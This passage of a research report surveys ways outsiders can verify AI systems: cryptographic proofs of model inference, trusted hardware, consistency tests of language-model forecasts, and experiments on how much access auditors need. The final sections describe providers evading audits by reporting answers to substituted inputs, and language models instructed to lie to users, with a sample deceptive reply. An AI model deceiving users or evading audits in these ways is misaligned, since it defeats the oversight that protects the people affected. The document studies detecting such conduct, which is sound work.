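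Under this arrangement, customers wait about 0.23 seconds, and the provider does the proof work afterwards on a random selection of queries. That work averages 9.7 seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters. The selection need not grow with the number of customers. If a lender had used another model for one application in 1,000, a random check of 7,600 applications would miss this about once in 2,000 audits. Franzese and colleagues assume that the provider, customers and auditor don't collude, that the provider can't invent customers, and that customers describe themselves truthfully.

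A system can pass this audit and still break the rule that individuals be treated equally. OATH equalises approval rates by giving each group its own cut-off, so an applicant whose score lies between the two cut-offs would get a different decision if she belonged to the other group. Whoever commissions a proof has to decide whether it should establish equal approval rates across groups or equal treatment of individuals.

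*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof that uses only the model's secret weights and some summary statistics about the two groups, without running the model on individual cases. The statistics include the difference in average income and how far individual incomes differ from the average, which a census office may already publish. The weights limit how much each layer of the model can magnify a difference in its inputs. For example, the function that turns the final sum into a score between 0 and 1 has a slope of at most 0.25, so sums that differ by 0.4 give scores that differ by at most 0.1. Combining such limits gives a ceiling on the gap between the groups, and the provider proves that it calculated this ceiling correctly.

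FairZK's proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with only 62,000 parameters, because it has to prove thousands of separate outputs. But FairZK covers only logistic regression and fully connected networks with a yes-or-no output, and a customer still needs a separate proof that the certified model was used in her case. FairZK's ceiling also applies only to the gap between the groups' average scores. If everyone in one group scored 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, the gap would be only 0.02, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would approve everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

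### Proving what a language model wrote

A lending assistant that reads applications would probably use a language model, which would be much larger than the network in the FairZK test. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available model, has about 680 times as many parameters as that network, and Llama 4 Maverick has about 8,500 times as many. FairZK's ceiling also doesn't apply to models that write text, so the provider would have to prove individual replies.

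Until recently, producing these proofs was slow even for modest models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens (words or parts of words) from GPT-2 Large, a model released in 2019, took almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with seven billion parameters. The best figures from 2026 come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026), which presents a system of the same name and compares it with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. The tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times below are only a rough guide.

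| System | Model | Parameters | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | one run of the model | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 |

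A proof also requires a function that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models don't do this as companies normally run them. Their arithmetic involves rounding, and the rounded result depends on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. That order can change with the software and with how many requests the chip handles together. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and fixes every rounding step. The converted Qwen2.5-32B chooses the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The lender would have to serve the converted model to its customers, because otherwise the proof would be about a system that nobody uses.

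A lender could afford these proofs. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If each application fits within that length, proofs for the auditor's 400 pairs would cost about $51 and take one graphics chip about 21 hours. Proving the decisions on all 100,000 applications in a year, once with the real name and once with a substitute, would cost about $12,800 and take one chip 214 days.

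Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The lender in this example would produce that many in about five weeks. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, and checkers who may see the applications.

FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison, a FlashProve proof normally checks only the model's single most likely next token. It does not check random sampling, and a reply the provider has cut short passes as complete. Each commitment to the weights can also be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit that needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

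A proof about the model covers only the step from the full prompt to the reply. If the lender adds secret instructions to each application or filters the replies, it also has to commit to the instructions and the filter, because they can change the decision as easily as the weights can.

A provider could also choose a weaker check that takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to every intermediate value of a computation, then reveal only the values and weights along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12, but each check examines only the part of the computation on that path.

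Scaramuzza and colleagues surveyed research on such proofs and found that most of it concerns a model's outputs and that researchers have neglected data preparation and training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since applied proofs of training to language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving took 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge, not counting the time needed to commit to the weights.

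### Certificates that fail on fresh data

A proof that a model did well on an audit set is only as informative as the audit set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be validly certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data yet be right on less than 30% of new cases from the same source.

In such a case, the cryptography works and the certificate correctly describes the committed model's performance on the audit data. The mistake is to assume that the result applies to other data. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed to this problem. Three of the six were exposed only conditionally, because their designers did not specify when the provider sees the audit data but suggested using public data sets. Luck and colleagues rated the other three schemes, including OATH,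 as resilient, but even these certify only the audit set or the queries that customers have already sent.

Their remedy is to make the audit data independent of the model and its training data by fixing the order of events. The provider first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random and sends them to the provider, which proves how the committed model performs on them. The provider may see the audit data at this stage because it can no longer change the model or substitute other answers. The commitment therefore makes it unnecessary to hide the audit set, as Godinot and colleagues do in their oblivious audits.

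Luck and colleagues also work out how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured rate on n cases is no higher than t + δ, where δ is a margin for sampling error. The chance of failing a model that meets the target is then at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

and so is the chance of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, or 40,000 cases and a margin of one, both chances are below one in 1,000.

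The same calculation works for the share of pairs that breach the name rule. If the auditor tolerates a breach rate of 1% and tests 40,000 pairs, the lender passes if no more than 2% of the tested pairs are in breach, and a pass means that the true rate is very probably no higher than 3%. If the auditor instead allowed no breaches, a pass on about 690 pairs would show with the same confidence that the true rate is below 1%. But a lender with a true rate of 0.5% would usually fail that test, while it would almost certainly pass the larger one.

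The main difficulty with the remedy is supplying the data. The audit normally reveals the test cases to the provider, so the auditor can't reuse them for a later version of the model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data for every audit, auditing customers' queries continuously as OATH does, or adding further cryptography that keeps the cases hidden during the audit. Fresh test cases don't help verify claims about how a provider trained its model, because the provider necessarily chooses the training data.

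### Trusted hardware

A provider can run its system on a chip that certifies which software is running, instead of producing a proof. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. When the software starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the chip's secret key, producing a statement called an attestation. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the software she expects. She also supplies a random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that the provider can't reuse an old one.

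The attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether that software treats applicants equally. Someone independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces a program with the same fingerprint. If the lender loads the model's weights or instructions separately, the fingerprint has to cover those files too, or the lender could replace them unnoticed.

The chip simply runs the model, so the lender doesn't have to convert it to whole-number arithmetic or spend 41 to 50 times as long on a proof as on the reply itself, the ratio Solberg reports for Sable. The environment can also protect both sides' secrets. The lender could load its model, the auditor could load her 400 pairs, and a program that both had inspected would release only the number of breaches.

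In return, the outsider has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip well and guard its keys. She also has to trust that the chip can withstand tampering by the provider, which may have the machine in its own building and plenty of time. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign false attestations that look exactly like true ones. Solberg points out that a cryptographic proof requires no such trust in hardware and that anyone can check it at any later time.

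An attestation also covers only the machine that issued it. A lender could pass an audit on a protected machine and then serve its customers from an ordinary one, unless the customers' own software requires an attestation every time it connects.

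## Experiments on whether reported breaches are real

A proof or an attestation can establish that a particular system gave two particular answers. The lender can accept this and still deny the breach by arguing that the applications weren't equivalent, that the answers didn't really differ, or that the assistant would have given different answers even to the same application submitted twice. How often such arguments succeed depends mainly on how exact the rule is. There is almost nothing to dispute when the rule comes from chess, but when researchers reread reported breaches of rules about ordinary language, they rejected more than a third of them.

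### Chess positions and criminal records

In their 2023 tests of the chess program Leela, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling. They rotated or mirrored each board in seven ways and recorded the largest change in the program's valuation. On the program's scale of −1 to 1, this change exceeded 0.25 in 0.6% of positions. Outsiders who know the rules of chess can confirm that the boards are equivalent. If they have the program, they can also repeat the valuations, because the researchers ran it in a mode that always gives the same position the same value.

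The two sides could still disagree about how large a difference has to be to count, because a chess program examines only some of the possible continuations and its valuations are therefore approximate. The valuation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, but by more than 0.75 in only 0.02%. The threshold also affects how useful a directed search appears to be. The genetic algorithm found differences above 0.75 nine times as often as random sampling did (0.09% of positions against 0.01%), but it found differences above 0.05 less often (8.9% against 15.0%).

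Another chess rule, slightly less exact, requires the program's valuation to stay about the same after its own recommended move. Fluri and colleagues don't count small changes as failures, since the value may drift a little as the game nears its end. However, in one position from a master-level game, the recommended move reduced Black's estimated chance of winning from 68% to 0%.

Their bail test applied a similar method to a language model. They gave the records of 1,560 real suspects to GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model. For each suspect, they also wrote ten variants with a better or worse criminal record and the same demographic details. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Few lawyers would dispute that a felony is worse than a misdemeanour, and the model had to answer yes, no or undecided, so differences between answers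 are easy to see. A sceptic could reasonably ask for repeat runs, because the answers from OpenAI's models varied a little even at their least random setting.

### Forecasts and guaranteed profits

The laws of probability are as exact as the rules of chess, but the events they apply to have to be described in words. Fluri and colleagues paired "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about half or less, so exactly one of the two answers must be yes. They put such questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1. Under the negation rule, which requires the two probabilities to add up to 100%, a score above 0.2 means they add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. The table gives the share of tests that scored above 0.2.

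| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise (or only fall) does so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Each rule has its own scoring formula, so the rows aren't comparable. Paleka and colleagues found a common unit in betting. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, and will trade at those odds. Someone sells the forecaster two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the event happens and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out exactly one dollar, so she gains 20 cents whatever happens. Economists call such a guaranteed profit arbitrage, and philosophers call the set of bets a Dutch book.

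The profit measures inconsistency only if something limits the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test for this reason, since anyone who can make a sure profit can multiply it by betting more. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market that changes its prices as people trade and can lose only a limited amount. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit in this market is

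V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The 60% and 60% forecasts score about 0.04. The threshold for a breach is 0.01, the score for forecasts of 50% and 60%, which total 110%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score nearly 0.06. The formula penalises errors near 0% or 100% more heavily because the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more to a bettor than the difference between 40% and 50%. By the 0.01 threshold, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule in 58% of tests with questions from prediction markets and 52% of tests with questions from news articles.

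Newer models still break these rules. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall within certain numerical ranges. Each model answered 14 such questions for each stock and date, each in a separate session. The numerical ranges fix the logical relations between the questions, so a loose paraphrase can't explain a breach.

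Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to one unit. On their measure, the 60% and 60% forecasts score 0.10, because the 20-cent profit requires stakes of two dollars. They show that the score is also the distance to the nearest consistent set of forecasts, where distance is the largest change to any one probability. Here, both forecasts must move ten percentage points, to 50%. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the average score ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose forecasts were therefore about 20 percentage points from consistency on average. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of a score.

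In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found large inconsistencies in a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100% (a mean squared error of 0.047).

On the other hand, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it evaluated did very well on two consistency measures. One covers pairs of outcomes where the first implies the second, such as a bitcoin price above $220,000 and one above $200,000, and the other covers outcomes that exclude each other. The way researchers ask the questions may explain part of the difference. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the inconsistency almost disappeared. They used separate sessions in their main test because different users of a deployed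 system ask their questions separately. An auditor of a system that answers one customer at a time should also use separate sessions.

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant remarks to the query, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of these made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent, in some cases by a factor of ten. One of the largest effects came from a remark in which the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A model that moves every forecast towards 70% will do so for both an event and its opposite, so the two probabilities will add up to far more than 100%.

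### Consistency as a guide to accuracy

Paleka and colleagues found strong correlations between consistency and accuracy for only some rules. The correlation was 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities on questions from prediction markets. For the negation rule on news questions it was −0.36, meaning that the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. With all ten rules combined, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

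Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between consistency and accuracy across their 15 models. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the inconsistency scores differed by a factor of nearly 100. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency but only 32 in accuracy. The accuracy figures are also less reliable, since several of the models may have been trained on the stock returns.

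Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it better. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, strong breaches of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong breaches of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Yuan and colleagues had a language model that hadn't been trained for the task reconcile related forecasts, which removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. They then trained a model to reconcile forecasts using the forecaster's written reasoning. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, but the score improved by only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning.

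Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced the opportunity for arbitrage, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

### Rules about ordinary language

Most systems an auditor would want to check take text and return text. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 consistency rules from earlier research and built a tool, LLMorph, that applies 36 of them. Under one rule, for example, adding a few spaces must not change the answer to a question. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now well out of date.

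The tool reported a breach in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual rules. Three of the researchers divided a sample of 937 reported breaches among themselves (the paper also gives the number as 967) and judged whether each was real. They confirmed about 62%. If an auditor reported 12 breaches under rules like these, reviewers would probably reject four or five of them.

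In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report that the share of false alarms averaged 38% but ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. The reviewers checked the same number of breaches from every combination of model, task and rule, so a rule that produced thousands of reports counted no more towards the average than one that produced a handful. The true share of false alarms among everything the tool reported could therefore be higher or lower than 38%. The reviewers had also built the tool themselves. To find out whether a second party would agree with them, two people would have to judge the same breaches independently.

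The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. The tool's simulated misspellings turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, and a model that fails to answer the second question hasn't contradicted itself. Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the task. Replacing "great" with "superb" doesn't affect most questions about a film, but it may rightly raise the score if the task is to rate how positive a review is.

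Other false alarms came from acceptable variation in the answers. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related may answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are correct. Such cases made up 24% of the false alarms in the task of naming relationships. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the tool did not recognise that "unknown" and a longer admission of ignorance mean the same thing.

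LLMorph makes these comparisons with a similarity score. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists match. By default, LLMorph treats answers as equivalent above 0.8 and, for rules that require a change, as different below 0.4. Cho and colleagues read sample outputs and chose limits that caught 75% of the breaches they considered real in that sample and missed the rest. Another auditor could choose different limits and report a different breach rate for the same answers. Terragni acknowledges that the score in effect becomes part of the test's definition of a correct result.

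None of these comparison problems arose when the model chose between three fixed labels to say whether one sentence follows from another. The auditor of the lending assistant can avoid them too by recording only whether the assistant recommends approval or refusal. Swapping a name also changes the text less than paraphrasing does. A name audit with fixed answers should therefore produce far fewer false alarms than LLMorph did, provided that the auditor changes every occurrence of the name. If the auditor also compares the assistant's written reasons, all the problems of comparing free text return.

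Cho and colleagues also compared the breaches with human-written labels for the original inputs. In about 27% of tests, the model's first answer was wrong but the rule held, usually because the model made a similar mistake both times. In about 11%, the first answer was right and the tool reported a breach. These are the cases where a consistency check can add something to an ordinary test with an answer key, although some will be false alarms.

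### Language models as judges of equivalence

A person can't read half a million pairs of answers, so researchers increasingly ask a language model whether two texts are equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find outcomes that imply one another, and Paleka and colleagues had a model reject sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relation.

Yuan and colleagues tested such a judge. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write sets of related questions, for example by negating an event, and a language model then rejected sets it judged faulty. They reviewed 150 approved sets by hand, 50 for each of three kinds of relation, and found no mistakes. With 95% confidence, this puts the share of faulty sets among those approved below about 2% overall and below 5.8% for each kind of relation.

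This is good evidence that the questions were sound, but weaker evidence that the judge was reliable. It approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, but nearly all the questions were already correct, so a judge that approved everything would have done almost as well. The review also covered only approved sets, so it can't show how many good ones the judge rejected. A fairer test would include pairs with known faults, such as a negation that leaves out the possibility of a tie, and count how many the judge caught. Yuan and colleagues were also judging precisely worded questions, and it may be harder to decide whether two long replies to a customer give the same advice.

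An auditor can catch wrongly reported breaches by reading the reported cases, of which the lender's audit had only 12. Real breaches that the judge wrongly passes are harder to catch, because they are among the 388 pairs that nobody planned to read. The auditor should therefore also read a random sample of the passes. By the rule of three from earlier, finding no missed breach in 100 of them would put the share of passes that are missed breaches below about 3%.

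The judge also shouldn't be the system being tested. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write paraphrases for their tests, although it was one of the three models under test, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. A provider could also complain of bias if an auditor used a competitor's model as the judge. The auditor's best answer is to publish the pairs so that the provider can read the disputed ones.

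### When the same question gets two answers

Even a perfect judge can't tell whether a breach will happen again. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the provider's software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely option. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely option, though Cho and colleagues note that some systems still choose randomly between exact ties.

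The hardware can also change an answer, through the same rounding that complicates proofs, because the order in which a chip adds numbers can vary with its workload. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In a language model the effect is tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from the new word.

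Chance alone can produce many apparent breaches. If an assistant approves an application 90% of the time, two runs on the same application will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If an auditor changed the applicant's name between runs and 18% of pairs disagreed, that rate would not be evidence that the name affected the decision.

The auditor can separate the two effects by running each version many times. Let a be the probability of approval with one name and b the probability with the other. A pair with different names splits with probability

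a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

while two runs with the same name split with probability 2a(1 − a) or 2b(1 − b). The first figure exceeds the average of the other two by exactly (a − b)². If the assistant always approves one name and always refuses the other, the excess is 100% and a single pair reveals it. But if the approval rates are 90% and 80%, pairs with different names split 26% of the time and identical pairs 25%.

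A name can therefore lower an applicant's chance of approval by ten percentage points while raising the rate of split pairs by only one point. An auditor counting splits would need roughly 15,000 pairs of each kind for that one-point difference to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out chance. Comparing the two approval rates directly takes about 100 runs of each version. The runs have to be independent, so the auditor must make sure that the provider isn't storing the first answer and sending it again.

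Chance explained only a minority of the breaches. Fluri and colleagues asked the models each forecasting question four times and concluded that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong breaches. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B every question five times and got the same answer each time in 95% of cases. Averaging the five runs made the forecasts only slightly more consistent.

Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the original failure, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know where a model is weak, but 38% of the reported breaches occurred in no more than half of the runs, and an auditor who took one of those to a regulator could easily find that it didn't recur. The researchers didn't rerun the tests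 that had passed, so occasional breaches are probably more common than the first run suggests.

Repetition doesn't show that a breach is real. Of the breaches that reviewers had confirmed, 21% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly altered input. If the alteration changes a question's meaning, the answer can differ from the original question's answer in every run. Repeated runs rule out chance, but someone still has to read the original and altered inputs to check that they mean the same thing.

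### What others need to rerun a check

A second party can settle these disputes only if the auditor has published enough to repeat the test. The experiments suggest the following.

- The full text of every input and answer, including the pairs that passed. The results file that *LLMORPH* describes contains these, along with the verdict on each pair. The method of generating the inputs is not enough, since the model that wrote Cho and colleagues' paraphrases offered no way to fix its random choices and could word them differently next time.
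- The method of comparing answers, with any similarity threshold, or the judge's exact version and instructions.
- The version of the model, the date, the settings and the company that served it. Andrews and Sarkar list the hosting company for each of their 15 models, because the same open model can run on different hardware and software elsewhere.
- The number of runs, with the random seed for each where the provider accepts one.
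- The treatment of failed requests. Andrews and Sarkar retried any query that ended in an error, a refusal or a malformed answer, and report 4,744 retries in their main series of 345,500 requests. In a name audit, the auditor should also count the refusals for each group, because if the assistant declines to answer more often for one group's names, retrying until it answers would conceal exactly the difference that the audit is looking for.
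- Copies of any outside material the system used. Paleka and colleagues wanted to test a well-known forecasting system but couldn't reproduce it, because it relied on a Google news service that was no longer available.

Even with all this, a rerun may not give identical answers. Andrews and Sarkar used the Claude models through services that accepted neither a temperature nor a seed, so outsiders cannot repeat a particular random draw. The second party can only check whether the breach rate is about the same, and the two sides should agree beforehand on how close it has to be. Andrews and Sarkar did most of their work on GPT-OSS-120B partly because its weights are public, which makes the results easier to replicate. Rerunning a test on a closed model also requires the provider to still offer the version the auditor tested.

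A provider can tune its system to published pairs, so the auditor should release them only after the test and write new ones for the next test, using the same published method.

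## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

The tests of forecasters and language tasks used only queries and found many breaches. An auditor could test the lending assistant the same way, without seeing its weights. Researchers disagree about how much she would miss, and several have measured what an auditor gains from more access.

### The case for deeper access and the case against

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries tends to find the faults she already suspects. With access to the model's weights, she can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use this to search for failures instead of finding them by chance. She can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether abilities that the developer tried to remove come back.

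One of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. Suppose a model must give conservatives and liberals the same answer. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect matching pairs of answers. If she can also read the activations, she can train a classifier on them to predict the user's politics. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence than matching answers that the model will follow the rule on inputs she never tried. The same test would be less useful for the lender's name rule, because a model that reads the whole form probably represents the name somewhere, and finding that representation wouldn't show that the name affects the decision.

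Providers answer that outsiders don't need such access and that granting it risks leaks. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking its outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The worry about leaks is more concrete. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Goyal and colleagues add that access to a model can expose personal data as well as trade secrets.

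Cen and Alur list lower risk as one advantage of black-box access, but some risk remains. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with ordinary query access worked out characteristics of a model or extracted parts of its training data.

Casper and colleagues also think providers can manage the risks of deeper access. An auditor could run analyses on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Remote access still needs careful design, because some intermediate values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would also have to rule on requests the provider refused.

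### Measuring access, queries and computing power together

Goyal and colleagues treat the dispute as a question of how much access and computing power an auditor needs. In their experiments, the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to audit from examples with known results. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries were available to it, and how many parameters it had, which they used to represent computing power. They trained a probe 64 times at every combination, with different random choices each time, and compared the results.

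The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's rates of favourable predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding a large gap in some and penalising it in others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries and the model's responses to them.

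More queries reduced the average error in the measured gap by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can already see outputs mainly needs more of them. If both groups have approval rates near 50%, the difference measured from 50 queries per group has a standard error of ten percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes about 5,000 queries per group.

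Computing power probably helped only because of how the experiment was designed. The probe had to learn from examples how to subtract one average from another, which a real auditor can do on a pocket calculator. With 100 queries, it also had to take in 5,450 numbers at once, which left the smallest probes with one or two neurons per layer.

### Detecting answers to a different input

The second task was to catch a developer who reports the model's response to a different input, as the lender could do by submitting only one application from each pair to its assistant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. For each query, they looked for a substitute input as similar to it as possible that received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The probe took the query and the reported response as input and predicted whether the response was to that query.

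AUROC measured the probe's performance. It is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen altered response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50 however many queries and parameters it had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the average AUROC, taken over all the amounts of data and computing power, to about 0.58. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it to about 0.64, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input raised it to about 0.69. These averages include probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing. Performance improved up to about 100 queries per model and then levelled off.

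The access an auditor needs depends on how careful the cheat is. When the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction, ignoring confidence, an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. Such inputs lie close to the model's dividing line, so their scores were suspiciously near zero.

A yes or no answer doesn't show which input produced it, so no amount of analysis can make up for the missing access. An auditor with check questions can get around this because she already knows some of the true answers. An auditor who had the weights could run the right input herself and compare the answers. Goyal and colleagues tested levels of access only up to the activations, not the weights.

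### Detecting lies

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When a user asked whether Bishkek is the name of a city, Llama had been told to deceive and replied that it was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counts as a lie only if the model judges the statement correctly under neutral conditions. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

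The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also the probabilities of its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Almost all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

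Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. On Mistral, a probe given word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts scored 0.856, and a probe given activations from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.849. A provider that wanted to keep its activations private could therefore have offered ten times as many transcripts instead. On Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts did not make up for the missing activations. The probe without them scored 0.884, while a probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.983. A regulator who used the Mistral results to decide how many transcripts can replace activations would be badly wrong about Qwen.

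These figures probably overstate how much access to activations helps, because the probe was poor at judging text. It received the reply as compressed word counts, without word order, and could not look up facts, whereas a person with an atlas can check that Bishkek is a city. The activations also came from runs that included the hidden instructions, so, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have learned to detect an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

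The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. For probes given all the layers and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it otherwise gets right. On Llama, the probe given every layer scored 0.49 in this setting, compared with 0.57 for the probe given text and word probabilities. On average, more training data made the probes given hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lies.

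### How far the results carry

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had 865 parameters each. The probes also learned from answers that no working auditor has, such as the true gaps of more than a thousand similar models. Goyal and colleagues intend the method for researchers in controlled settings, who can then advise on what auditors should receive. They note that a better audit method might do more with the same resources. The experiments did not test the techniques that Casper and colleagues value most, such as retraining a model or using its weights to search for failures.

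Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used more realistic targets. They trained eight models on the records of stroke patients to predict death or dependency, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and mixed these with the originals. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, then audited all 32 models three times with access only to their predictions. In some copies, the flaw broke a monotonicity rule by reversing the effect of an established risk factor, so that greater age, for example, could lower the predicted risk.

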